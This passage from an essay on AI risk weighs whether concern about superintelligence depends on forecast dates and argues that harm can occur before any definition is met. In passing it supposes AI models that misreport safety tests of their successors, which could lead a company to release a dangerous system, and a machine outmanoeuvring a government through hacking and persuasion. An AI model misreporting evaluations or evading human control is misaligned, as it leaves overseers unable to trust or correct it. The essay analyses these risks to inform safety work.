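The seventy-year history of AI is also a poor guide to risk. Deep Blue only chose chess moves, so its good behaviour is no evidence of how an agent with a bank account and a year-long project would behave. The relevant record covers only the last few years, and experiments on current models are a better source than the history of the AI winters.

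### Whether concern depends on the date

Many people who worry about superintelligence say that the forecasts don't matter much. In his 2015 review of Bostrom's book, Brundage complained that articles dismissing the danger kept pointing to the limits of existing AI. He thought they missed the point, because keeping highly intelligent machines safe is hard enough to justify serious research now, even if the machines are decades or more away.

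The argument depends on how long preparation takes relative to how soon superintelligence might arrive. Suppose safety research takes 20 years, and the chance of superintelligence is 10 percent within 20 years, 20 percent within 30, and 50 percent within 60. Research that starts today has a 10 percent chance of finishing too late, and research that starts in ten years has a 20 percent chance. The delay doubles the risk even though the chance of superintelligence doesn't reach 50 percent for 60 years.

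This is a good answer to anyone who says superintelligence is decades away and so needn't concern us yet. Forecasts are still relevant, because the chance of an early arrival has to be large enough to matter. Davidson's formula gives AGI a 5 percent chance within 20 years if the first-year chance was 1 in 300, but only 0.6 percent if it was 1 in 3,000. The expected date also affects what people should do. A government that expected superintelligence in three years might halt some projects, while one that expected it in fifty might fund doctorates.

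The argument also depends on early work being useful. Brundage admitted that none of Bostrom's better solutions was detailed enough to put into practice soon. Researchers in 2015 couldn't experiment on the language models of 2026, so a year of safety research now may achieve as much as several years did then. If so, waiting did less harm than the example suggests. The case for starting early is stronger for work that takes years however good the tools are, such as training researchers or negotiating a treaty.

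Companies can increase their efforts quickly. At OpenAI, the documented time that staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, though more hours of work do not guarantee a solution. Growth also picked up significantly only after the company responded to what it calls the "Hugging Face incident" in July, named after a company that hosts AI models. That is a reason to start early, since the first incident with a much more capable system might be harder to recover from.

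### Harm before any definition is met

A simpler reply to the sceptics is that AI can do serious harm without being superintelligent by any definition. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention Linux flaws of a kind that lets someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it.

Weak abilities can be dangerous too. If a company relied on its models to test the safety of the next ones, and the models wrote up their results as Owen and Bye's did, the company might release a dangerous system believing it had passed. This could happen even if the models were no cleverer than the staff, as long as the staff were too busy to check the results.

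Companies already act on dangers of this kind, whether or not their systems count as superintelligent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training work after the Hugging Face incident while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. OpenAI also says it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement safely, although it is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

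This reply succeeds, but it supports a different conclusion, that people have reason to repair software, check AI research and limit what agents can do. It doesn't show that humanity might permanently lose control. Someone who argues from criminals using AI to human extinction must also defend premises 4 and 5.

A defence of premise 4 doesn't need the word "superintelligence". A machine that was bad at poetry and housework could still outmanoeuvre a government if it were good enough at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. It would not meet Bostrom's definition, but it would be about as dangerous as a machine that did. Researchers can measure hacking fairly well and have begun to measure forecasting. They have no good test of whether a machine could outmanoeuvre an institution that was trying to stop it, and a realistic test would be dangerous to run.
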